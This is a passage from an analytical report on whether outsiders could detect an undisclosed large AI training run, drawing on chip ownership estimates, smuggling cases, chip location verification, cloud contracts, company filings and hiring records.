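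Estimates for other makers are less certain. After Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. It also raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, mainly because it now believed Google had switched to newer models sooner than it had assumed. Errors this large matter to anyone investigating Amazon or Google, because both design chips for their own data centers and there is no ordinary sale to a customer.

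### Estimating who owns them

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia occasionally discloses their combined share of its data center revenue, which is usually about half. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide this share among the five companies. It attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8% to Oracle.

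Epoch AI then checks the result against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's total spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI capacity. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised its estimate of the share to 13%. The reasoning is sensible, but an error of one percentage point in any of these shares would amount to a very large number of chips.

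Estimates can be much better for a company that publishes its own figures. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The additions work out at

$$\frac{290 \text{ MW}}{197{,}000 \text{ chips}} \approx 1{,}472 \text{ watts per chip}$$

This is very close to the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI expects for an H100 and its share of the other equipment, so the new chips were probably almost all H100s or the similar H200s.

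News reports of individual orders need checking too. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the Stargate site in Abilene. That is $100,000 a chip, about twice the usual price, so either the money covered more than those chips or one of the figures was wrong.

Even a perfect list of chip owners would often not show which company carried out a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing, so the chips they use are delivered under the name of Microsoft, Amazon or another provider. xAI owned most of its chips, but it trained Grok 2 on Oracle's.

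### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They report that of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

The paper calls these "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which would put the total at about 20 million. The traced chips seem to belong to only seven companies. The five hyperscalers held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 14.3 million. Adding 550,000 for SpaceXAI and 850,000 for CoreWeave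 gives 15.7 million.

There seems to be no newer complete count, and Epoch AI's estimates of the hyperscalers' share also stop at the end of 2025. The number of chips without a named owner has probably grown since then. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, and in the quarter that ended in January 2026 its sales grew fastest among customers other than the hyperscalers.

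The table shows how many 100-day runs the unattributed chips could support at once, assuming 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation as before. Training at 16-bit precision would halve these numbers.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Runs of 5e26 FLOP | Runs of 5e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" owners and China | 4.48 million | 53 | 5 |
| "Other" owners only | 3.36 million | 40 | 4 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of chips that would remain untraced | About 1 million | 12 | 1 |

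Some of these chips were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take three months to go into service, only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use. If the same proportion of the "other" owners' chips were in use, those chips could have supported 32 runs of the smaller size.

That is still a lot of capacity, but most of it is not secret. Epoch AI thinks the most important other owners are probably the dozens of smaller cloud companies, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Many projects backed by foreign governments also belong here, and Nvidia says such projects provided about 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. The rest includes ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories. "Untraced" often means only that Epoch AI has not made a separate estimate for the owner. Even Tesla counts as "other" in its charts, although Tesla has published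 its total of 120,000 H100-equivalents.

The total is also a poor guide to how many chips any one owner has. Forty companies with 84,000 H100-equivalents apiece could each train a model the size of Grok 4. If the same chips were split among a thousand companies with 3,400 each, none could do it in 100 days without renting or borrowing more.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the seven companies, leaving "on the order of a million". They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is a reasonable rough guess, but the remainder is a small difference between large estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents. A single accounting mistake was therefore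 as large as the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be untraceable. (Their total of 20.2 million suggests that they used the corrected figures.)

The limit also applies only to hidden clusters of untraced chips, not to undisclosed use of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents whose owners are known.

### Smuggling as a test of outside detection

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how well outsiders notice large deliveries that somebody is trying to hide. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have sent chips there through front companies and other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which involve a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Many of these allegations remain unproven in court.

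| Case | Chips allegedly diverted or missing | H100-equivalents | Public source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | About 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | 50,000 | About 111,000 | Bloomberg investigation |
| A broker called "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 | Press investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea agreement |

The first two cases account for almost 90% of the computing capacity in the whole collection. Prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025. The indictment became public in early 2026, between seven months and a year after those shipments. US export officials had become suspicious long before that and had stopped some shipments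 to the front company, but they did not announce it. Court filings seldom explain what first alerted investigators.

The smuggling allegation against Megaspeed came from comparing two counts of its Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's own survey of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is suspicious but does not prove smuggling, since some chips could have been in storage or on their way to a site. Epoch AI considers it possible that none were diverted.

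Inspections can also fail to prevent diversion. William's $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes this case but leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the visit apparently didn't prevent the diversion.

Other reporters investigated the trade from the buyers' side. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in China in 2024, and a *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Sellers have to advertise, so they are easier to find than a company that keeps the chips for itself.

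Nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. Combining this with evidence from the Chinese market, it estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips probably came mostly from the "other" category, so they might make up about a fifth of it.

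A single case can change such estimates considerably. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the central estimate for smuggling in 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents before the Supermicro indictment and 312,000 after it. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from a Washington research institute, existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on the trade.

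The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases each involved more computing capacity than the 84,000 H100-equivalents needed for a training run of 5e26 FLOP. Outsiders learned of them only after months or years. This delay is the most worrying fact, because a 100-day run could easily have finished by then.

The smuggling cases don't provide a detection rate that applies to a secret run by an American company. Smuggling is a crime, so investigators have a reason to look and the power to demand records. A company that lawfully buys chips for a secret run would attract less official attention, but it would also have less reason to use front companies, and its purchases might appear in ordinary accounts.

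### Verifying where chips are

Chips would be much harder to divert if their location could be verified. In one common proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other device has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. Signals in fibre-optic cables travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the limit would be about 1,000 km over fibre.

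Delays on the network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The main weakness is that if the owner could copy the key, a small device in the permitted country could respond in place of a chip on another continent. The method is also too imprecise to identify a building, although it could often show that a chip had left a region.

Location checks would be most useful with a registry that listed where every chip was supposed to be. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them, and found a chip location registry in seven. They think tracking new chips from the factory is technically feasible because so few companies make them, but they did not examine the legal and commercial obstacles. Investigators have no such registry today and must rely on the records described above. A future registry would also have to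 cover the millions of chips already sold, probably by requiring their owners to declare them.

Nuclear inspections show the danger of relying on declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that an early system focused on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments later added wider inspection powers and tips from intelligence agencies, and Baker found no known major failures of the strengthened system. A chip registry would probably need similar support, since checking the listed chips would not reveal unlisted ones.

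Even a perfect registry would not reveal undisclosed use, because every chip would be exactly where it was supposed to be.

### Whether a delivery suggests training

Most AI chips can do both training and inference. Google DeepMind uses Google's chips for both, and companies that buy Nvidia's main chips use those for both too. A delivery of H100s or GB200s is therefore almost no evidence of whether the buyer plans to use them for training or inference.

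Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, is better suited to inference than to pre-training. ChinaTalk says it has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but it can move data to and from memory very quickly, which matters more for inference. A company would need about 560,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 84,000 H100s. A company that received only H20s would more likely be planning to serve a model than to pre-train a very large one. The chips could still be useful for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate so many answers.

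The buyer's business can be a better clue to how chips will be used than the type of chip. Tesla's main AI product is software for driving cars, and most of its inference runs on computers inside the cars, so chips that Tesla buys for a data center are probably for training or research. The same chips delivered to a company with a popular chatbot could be for training, research or inference.

Chips in a training run have to exchange a lot of data, but a purchase of networking equipment doesn't by itself show that a customer is training a model. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72 that already include a lot of networking, and customers buy these racks for inference as well. Networking made up 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue in one recent quarter, but that total doesn't show how any customer used the equipment. Orders for the equipment that connects thousands of racks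 would be more informative, particularly if the buyer claimed to be running many small, separate services. However, such orders are normally private, and a company might place one just to keep its options open.

### The delay between delivery and use

A delivery date gives only a rough idea of when a run could have begun. In early 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips into service. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of the year the delay had fallen to about five weeks, partly because CoreWeave could not afford to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage. A company still waiting for a building or a power connection might take much longer.

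Chips can also sit in inventory or with server assemblers before they reach the buyer. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and its published sales figures don't show how long servers spend with assemblers. If Nvidia reported a large increase in sales for the first quarter of a year, the chips might come into use in that quarter or the next. An employee's claim that a run began in March would be consistent with either.

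Delivery dates are more useful for ruling out a claim about new hardware. If the employee says the run used 84,000 H100-equivalents of a particular new chip, and reliable shipping records show that the first of those chips arrived a month after the run allegedly started, part of the account must be wrong.

### Companies that already have enough chips

How much a delivery reveals depends mostly on how many chips the company already had. A delivery of 84,000 H100-equivalents would be very surprising at a small company. Complete records showing that such a company had neither bought nor rented many chips would nearly refute the allegation.

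Deliveries of this size are routine for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Every 23 days, on average, OpenAI added enough capacity for another run of 5e26 FLOP, so finding one such addition would be almost no evidence of a secret run.

OpenAI would not have needed any new chips either. Epoch AI estimates that the company split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research, including training. If that was still true in December, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were available for research, ten times as many as the run required. OpenAI could have started the run by postponing some experiments, without taking any chips away from customers.

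## Cloud contracts and company accounts

A developer that rents its chips may not appear in delivery records, but it has to pay the chips' owner. Its contracts and accounts can show how much computing it controls and roughly how much of that serves customers.

The run of 5e26 FLOP needs 84,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or about 202 million chip-hours. Surveys from August 2025, cited by Epoch AI, put long-term rental at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for what Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or $4.50 an hour for each. At these prices the run would cost between $260 million and $910 million. That would stand out in most companies' accounts, but Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

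### How developers obtain computing

Companies that own their data centers, such as Google and SpaceX, report what they spend on equipment and how fast it loses value, but only for whole divisions. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025. Epoch AI believes this was mostly AI research, but it also includes legal costs and philanthropy. The run would be 2 to 5% of that total.

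Developers without data centers of their own usually sign cloud commitments, which require a minimum payment over several years. Anthropic has also begun leasing chips directly. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the company's listing document, puts Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment at $161.2 billion. A developer that needs capacity urgently can rent it for a short time at a higher price.

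Debt offerings can add detail, because lenders want to know what equipment they are paying for and when it will arrive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion offering. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries expected from 2027. A claim that Anthropic used those particular chips in 2026 would therefore be very doubtful.

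How much a company publishes depends mainly on whether it sells shares to the public. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became known only because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026. On 26 October it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US companies file before selling shares to the public. By then, a 100-day run that began on 1 January would have been over for more than six months.

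Leaked figures can be close to the filed ones. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025. The figure in the draft filing was $7.33 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), so the leaked figure was about 7% too low. But the $530 million difference could be more than the cost of the undisclosed run.

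A supplier's accounts sometimes reveal spending that its customer has not disclosed. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that Anthropic's contract to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus sites first appeared in SpaceX's filing. Epoch AI used CoreWeave's accounts in a similar way to study Meta, which had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $2 billion of revenue, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta must therefore have paid at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full contract rate. An analyst who assumed that all the contracted chips were running would have overestimated Meta's rented computing at CoreWeave by a factor of roughly three or more.

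### Three current contracts

| | Anthropic and Amazon | Anthropic and SpaceX | OpenAI and Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | At least $110 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | $300 billion, as announced in 2025 |
| Duration | May 2026 to April 2036 | Into 2029, with early exit | Five years |
| Capacity | Up to 5 GW | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 in the first agreement | 824 MW at one known site, by outside estimate |
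| Known location | New Carlisle, Indiana | Memphis area | Abilene, Texas |
| Stated use | Training and running Claude | Serving Claude subscribers, for Colossus 1 | Not specific |
| Not public | Share in use, division between training and inference, dates of runs | The same | The same |

Headline figures for cloud contracts can differ from the terms in company filings, as the Amazon contract shows. When the companies announced it in April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend $100 billion for up to 5 GW. The filing later gave a minimum of $110 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less.

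The 5 GW is a maximum, however, and the $110 billion is a minimum, so they don't describe the same amount of computing. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. If capacity grew steadily, it averaged 1.25 GW, and OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, $110 billion would buy only 0.85 GW for ten years. Amazon's own chips are probably cheaper, but hardly six times cheaper, so Anthropic could meet its minimum without ever using most of the 5 GW.

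Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX is much looser. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month when SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The maximum value had been $84.5 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September. The information about the Oracle contract comes from OpenAI's announcements, as reported in Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025), and OpenAI may have changed the terms since.

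Minimum payments commit a company to paying for chips whether or not it uses them. This gives it a strong incentive to keep them busy, and means that a training run on spare capacity might add nothing to its bill. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic recognises these costs as the computing becomes available, regardless of demand in that period. An outsider might therefore see no jump in spending when a secret run starts.

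### Checking the reconstruction of Anthropic's commitments

In November 2026 the Better Data Center Project published a map of Anthropic's data centers and associated power plants. It could assign only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of Anthropic's 15 GW of contracted capacity to specific sites. The project wanted to estimate emissions in 2028, so it counted planned buildings as well as working ones.

The 15 GW figure comes from an article by The Information about $517 billion of deals. That sum is close to the $518 billion in the draft filing, but the amended filing of early November gave $895.4 billion, so the 15 GW figure may be out of date. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) also warns against comparing the $518 billion directly with a later estimate of $807 billion, because the later estimate mixed fixed commitments with possible spending.

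Tom's Hardware found no gigawatt figures in the filing, so the only way to check is to convert dollars into power. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of the commitments are due in the twelve months after September 2026. At OpenAI's price of $13 billion per gigawatt per year, this would pay for about 5.4 GW. Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans gave similar figures in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*, of more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and twice as much in 2027.

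About $447.5 billion is due before December 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year, which would pay for an average of 8 GW. That average would fit either a fleet that grew to 15 GW late in the decade or one that levelled off below 10 GW. The company's documents are consistent with the reconstruction but do not confirm it. Even the mapped sites have an uncertainty of 3.7 GW, about 30 times the facility power needed for the 5e26 FLOP run.

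### How spending divides between customers and research

The best-known estimate of how a leading developer divides its computing is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports gave OpenAI's spending as $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brought research and training together to $5 billion. The underlying documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

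Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, those that directly produced released models. It estimated that the largest, for GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric means of these ranges imply 185 million chip-hours, close to the chip-time of the run of 5e26 FLOP, and a cost of about $390 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the research and training budget.

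Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that had published accounts before selling shares. Final runs made up 22.6% of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Most of the rest went on experiments, data generation and models the companies never released. The error ranges are wide. MiniMax's share without its video models, for instance, would be 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%.

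Denain and Wu count only released models as final runs, so they would count a secret run among the experiments. A low share for final runs therefore does not rule out another large run at the company.

Newer figures show less detail about research but a clearer division between research and customers.

| Developer and period | All computing | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use |
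|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $8 billion | About $8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion (later $7.33 billion) | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion, plus up to $0.64 billion for free users | At least $5.93 billion |

The 2025 split for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI, based on The Information's reporting. Tom's Hardware calculated the last row from the filing, and had to estimate the cost of free users. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not publish the split between research and training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, but there seems to be no published split for that year.

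A run of constant size takes up a smaller share of these budgets every year. The $390 million for GPT-4.5 would be 5.7% of OpenAI's computing bill for 2024, 2.4% of the bill for 2025 and 0.8% of the amount planned for 2026.

### The accounting test

In principle, an outsider could look for a secret training run by estimating the company's total computing capacity and subtracting what it needs for customers, announced training and known research. A large remainder would need an explanation.

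Anthropic at the start of 2026 is a good case because its filing shows how much it spent on customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the capacity of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 840,000 to 1.72 million. The estimate relies on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI widened the interval because OpenAI had an interest in the comparison.

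According to the accounts, 66 to 73% of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, training and internal use, depending on how much it cost to serve free users. For the final training runs of released models, the table uses 10 to 23% of research spending, with 12% as the central value. Denain and Wu found this range at the three developers. No such figure is available for Anthropic.

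| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in H100-equivalents | 840,000 | 1,190,000 | 1,720,000 |
| Share left after serving customers | 66% | 70% | 73% |
| Research, training and internal use | 554,000 | 833,000 | 1,256,000 |
| Share left after announced final runs | 77% | 88% | 90% |
| Remainder | 427,000 | 733,000 | 1,130,000 |

The outer columns combine the worst cases, which is too pessimistic. If the three errors are independent, the range for the remainder narrows to about 510,000 to 1.06 million. The calculation also assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing for research as for customers, although research and customer workloads may run on different chips.

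The run of 5e26 FLOP would need 84,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 11% of the central remainder and less than a sixth of the width of even the narrower range. At 16-bit precision it would need twice as many chips and still be hard to detect. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 by two methods, one based on power and the other on spending, which gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reasonably calls these estimates "virtually identical", though they differ by 100,000, which is more than the 84,000 the run would need.

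The main problem, which better measurements would not solve, is that outsiders have no independent figure for how much compute Anthropic normally needs for experiments, data generation and internal use of Claude. The 733,000 H100-equivalents must cover all of these, so they would have to be subtracted to identify a secret run. If the company made room for a secret run by postponing experiments, the total would be the same with or without the run. The test could detect only a run that made the total research budget implausibly large, and there is no agreed standard for a plausible research budget.

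The test is more useful for checking a claim of a very large run. A run of 5e27 FLOP needs 835,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which is more than the central estimate of remaining capacity. Anthropic could have started one in January 2026 only if its total capacity was well above the central estimate, or if it had stopped almost all other research or cut service to customers. An employee who alleged such a run would have to explain where the chips came from.

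That argument weakened within months. Anthropic's computing bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $3.3 billion to $9.9 billion. Higher prices accounted for some of the increase, but the company also had much more capacity, and by the autumn it might have had enough for the larger run.

### Sudden purchases and rationing

If a company started a large run without enough spare chips, it might rent more at short notice, limit how much customers could use its models, or let its service slow down. Outsiders can notice any of these, sometimes on the same day.

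Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Someone who had heard an allegation of a secret training run might conclude that the drop came from computing used for that run.

The company's explanation is that it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity because customer demand exceeded supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Short-term capacity costs considerably more than capacity under long contracts, so revenue per dollar spent on computing would fall even if the same share went to research. The $5 billion would rent 1.7 million H100-equivalents for the quarter at $1.30 an hour, but only 500,000 at $4.50. Without the prices, the accounts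 do not show how much computing Anthropic added, let alone how it was used.

Limits on customer usage can also have ordinary causes. In 2025, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became so popular that the company ran short of computing power and had to impose limits. Hardware delays can also cause shortages. Epoch AI notes that overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips for months in early 2025. A successful product launch or a data center failure could lead to the same user complaints as an undisclosed training run.

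The effect on customers depends on where the company gets the chips for the run. In the example above, serving customers took about 320,000 to 405,000 H100-equivalents. Taking all 84,000 needed for the run from that pool would cut the capacity for serving customers by 21 to 26%, which users would probably notice. Taking them from research would not affect customers.

Suppose a fast-growing developer limits its customers in 70% of quarters with a secret run and 60% of quarters without one. Observing limits then has a likelihood ratio of 1.17, which raises a 10% probability of a secret run to 11.5%. The evidence would be stronger if the limits appeared on the date the employee gave, with no new product or revenue growth to explain them. Even then, the company might have moved the chips to experiments or to an announced model.

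### What a cloud provider can see

The provider that rents out the chips is much better placed than an outsider. To send a bill and keep the machines working, it has to record how many chips the customer has, of what type, in which building and for how long. It can normally also measure:

- **Network traffic.** Training on thousands of chips produces heavy, regular traffic between them and relatively little with the outside world. A service for customers exchanges many small messages with the internet.
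- **Power and temperature.** A provider can measure individual rows of racks, where the training cycle described earlier is easier to detect than in the power use of the whole site.
- **Storage.** The copies of the model that a large run saves create bursts of very large files.

A provider could probably use these records to recognise a large pre-training run with some confidence. Reinforcement learning would be harder to tell from inference, although the answers generated during training would mostly stay inside the data center.

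The provider usually cannot see the model's name, the data or the purpose of a job. It could inspect an unprotected machine, but contracts and security controls normally restrict this, and encryption can prevent it. If the customer rents whole servers and runs its own software on them, the provider may be able to tell when one job ends and another begins only from changes in traffic and power.

A cloud provider knows more about a developer's inference when it also sells the developer's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers, and Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with these three companies. Each can count the requests that pass through its own service and could estimate how many chips they should require. It would not see the requests that customers send directly to Anthropic.

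No single provider sees all of Anthropic's computing work. Anthropic has written software that distributes this work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). If one provider's chips switched from inference to training, this could mean that a secret run had begun, or that Anthropic had moved its customers' work to another provider and replaced it with an announced run.

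Providers also have mixed motives. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and compete with it, so they might be curious about its work but reluctant to lower its value. A provider's records would be strong evidence that a large run took place, but the provider would have to compare them with the developer's announcements to know whether the run was undisclosed.

Some providers may know less about their customers' computing in the future. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies will provide the land and power for data centers and run them day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The operator would know how much electricity the machines used and how much heat they produced, but might not have access to the network or the software that assigns their work.

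## Hiring, staffing and publication patterns

Researchers design a training run, engineers keep it going, technicians replace failed servers, and contractors may write or grade some of the data. Many of these people have public profiles or publish papers, and their employers advertise jobs. But a large developer could staff a secret run with existing employees, which would leave most of these public traces unchanged.

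| Trace | What a secret run by a small group might change | What ordinary growth changes |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Nothing, if existing staff do the work | More advertisements, including for training engineers |
| Professional profiles | A few people change teams or leave their new job blank | Many new profiles and job titles |
| US visa filings | A filing for a new city, if foreign staff move there | More filings, mostly for existing offices |
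| Construction and operations staff | Nothing at an existing site; builders and technicians at a new one | New crews at every new site |
| Data-labelling contracts | Tasks with an unfamiliar model, if the run needs human feedback | More tasks, some also with unreleased models |
| Research papers | Some authors go quiet | Authors go quiet before a product launch, or when the company decides to publish less |

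No published study seems to have tested whether any of these traces can reveal an AI training run, so nobody knows their detection or false-alarm rates. The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how governments could detect secret AI projects. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only the two led by Aaron Scher include monitoring where researchers work.

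### Job advertisements and visa filings

Job advertisements are easy to collect, but employers do not intend to fill all the jobs they advertise. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) uses data from the job site Glassdoor to estimate that up to 21% of advertised jobs were of this kind. An extra advertisement costs little and keeps a supply of candidates available. The practice was most common in specialised industries and at larger companies, and the leading AI developers fit both descriptions. A burst of advertisements for training engineers may therefore not even show that a company is hiring them.

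The wording of a job advertisement is not a reliable sign of secrecy either. In the dissertation *Disclosing Labor Demand* (2022), Gurpal Sran found that private companies and companies that redact information write less specific advertisements, and that anonymous advertisements were more common in industries with a lot of trade secrecy. However, George Mason University's *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital* (2024) reports that companies facing intense technological competition list 27 more specific skills on average. Both findings could be right, because employers have to attract specialists without telling rivals too much, and they strike that balance differently.

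A job advertisement is more informative when it doesn't fit what the company says about itself. If a company claimed that it only built products on other developers' models, but advertised for engineers to run pre-training on 50,000 chips, the discrepancy would need an explanation. The advertisement would still only be evidence of a plan, and the run might never happen.

Before a US employer can hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa, it has to file a labor condition application with the Department of Labor. The application gives the job title, pay, dates and work address, and the department publishes data from the applications. An employer generally has to file a new one if it moves the worker to a different metropolitan area, so a secret project that sent foreign engineers to a new city might appear in that data.

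If the same engineers changed projects without changing offices, the company would usually have nothing new to file. The job title is also likely to be something like "software engineer", which could describe almost anyone at the company. An approved application does not prove that the person started work.

### Professional profiles

Researchers already use professional profiles to follow AI workers between companies. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) compares each job title and description with a list of 213 AI-related terms. A job counts as AI work if it matches at least one term. All other jobs, including those with no usable text, count as non-AI work.

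These rules are reasonable for measuring an industry but poor for finding a secret project. An engineer who lists only the title "member of technical staff" and leaves the description blank would probably not be counted as an AI worker. The study cites evidence that this kind of keyword matching has high precision, meaning that most of the jobs it labels as AI work are AI work. But precision does not measure how many AI jobs the method misses, and jobs on a secret project are more likely than most to be missed.

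However, profiles have revealed secret government projects. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, it emerged that intelligence workers had been listing the code names of secret programmes on LinkedIn, according to Vice. In May 2015 a group called Transparency Toolkit released ICWATCH, a searchable database of more than 27,000 people in the intelligence world. One of its makers said at 32C3, a hacker conference, that they had found the profiles by searching for terms such as code words from the Snowden documents.

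Techdirt's *Transparency Watch Releases Searchable Database Of 27,000 US Intelligence Workers* (2015) reports the group's claim that the profiles also contained code words that had not been public. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers create searchable database of intelligence operators*, the database's makers also tried to work out when people first mentioned each programme and how often. People seem to have kept disclosing such information despite the publicity, since Fortune (2022) found Americans still advertising their access to top-secret information.

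ICWATCH has no known error rate, because its makers had no complete list of secret programmes to compare it with. No one can tell from the code words that turned up how many programmes left no trace. Baker points out that the public would not know about nuclear weapons work that was kept secret well enough, and the same applies here.

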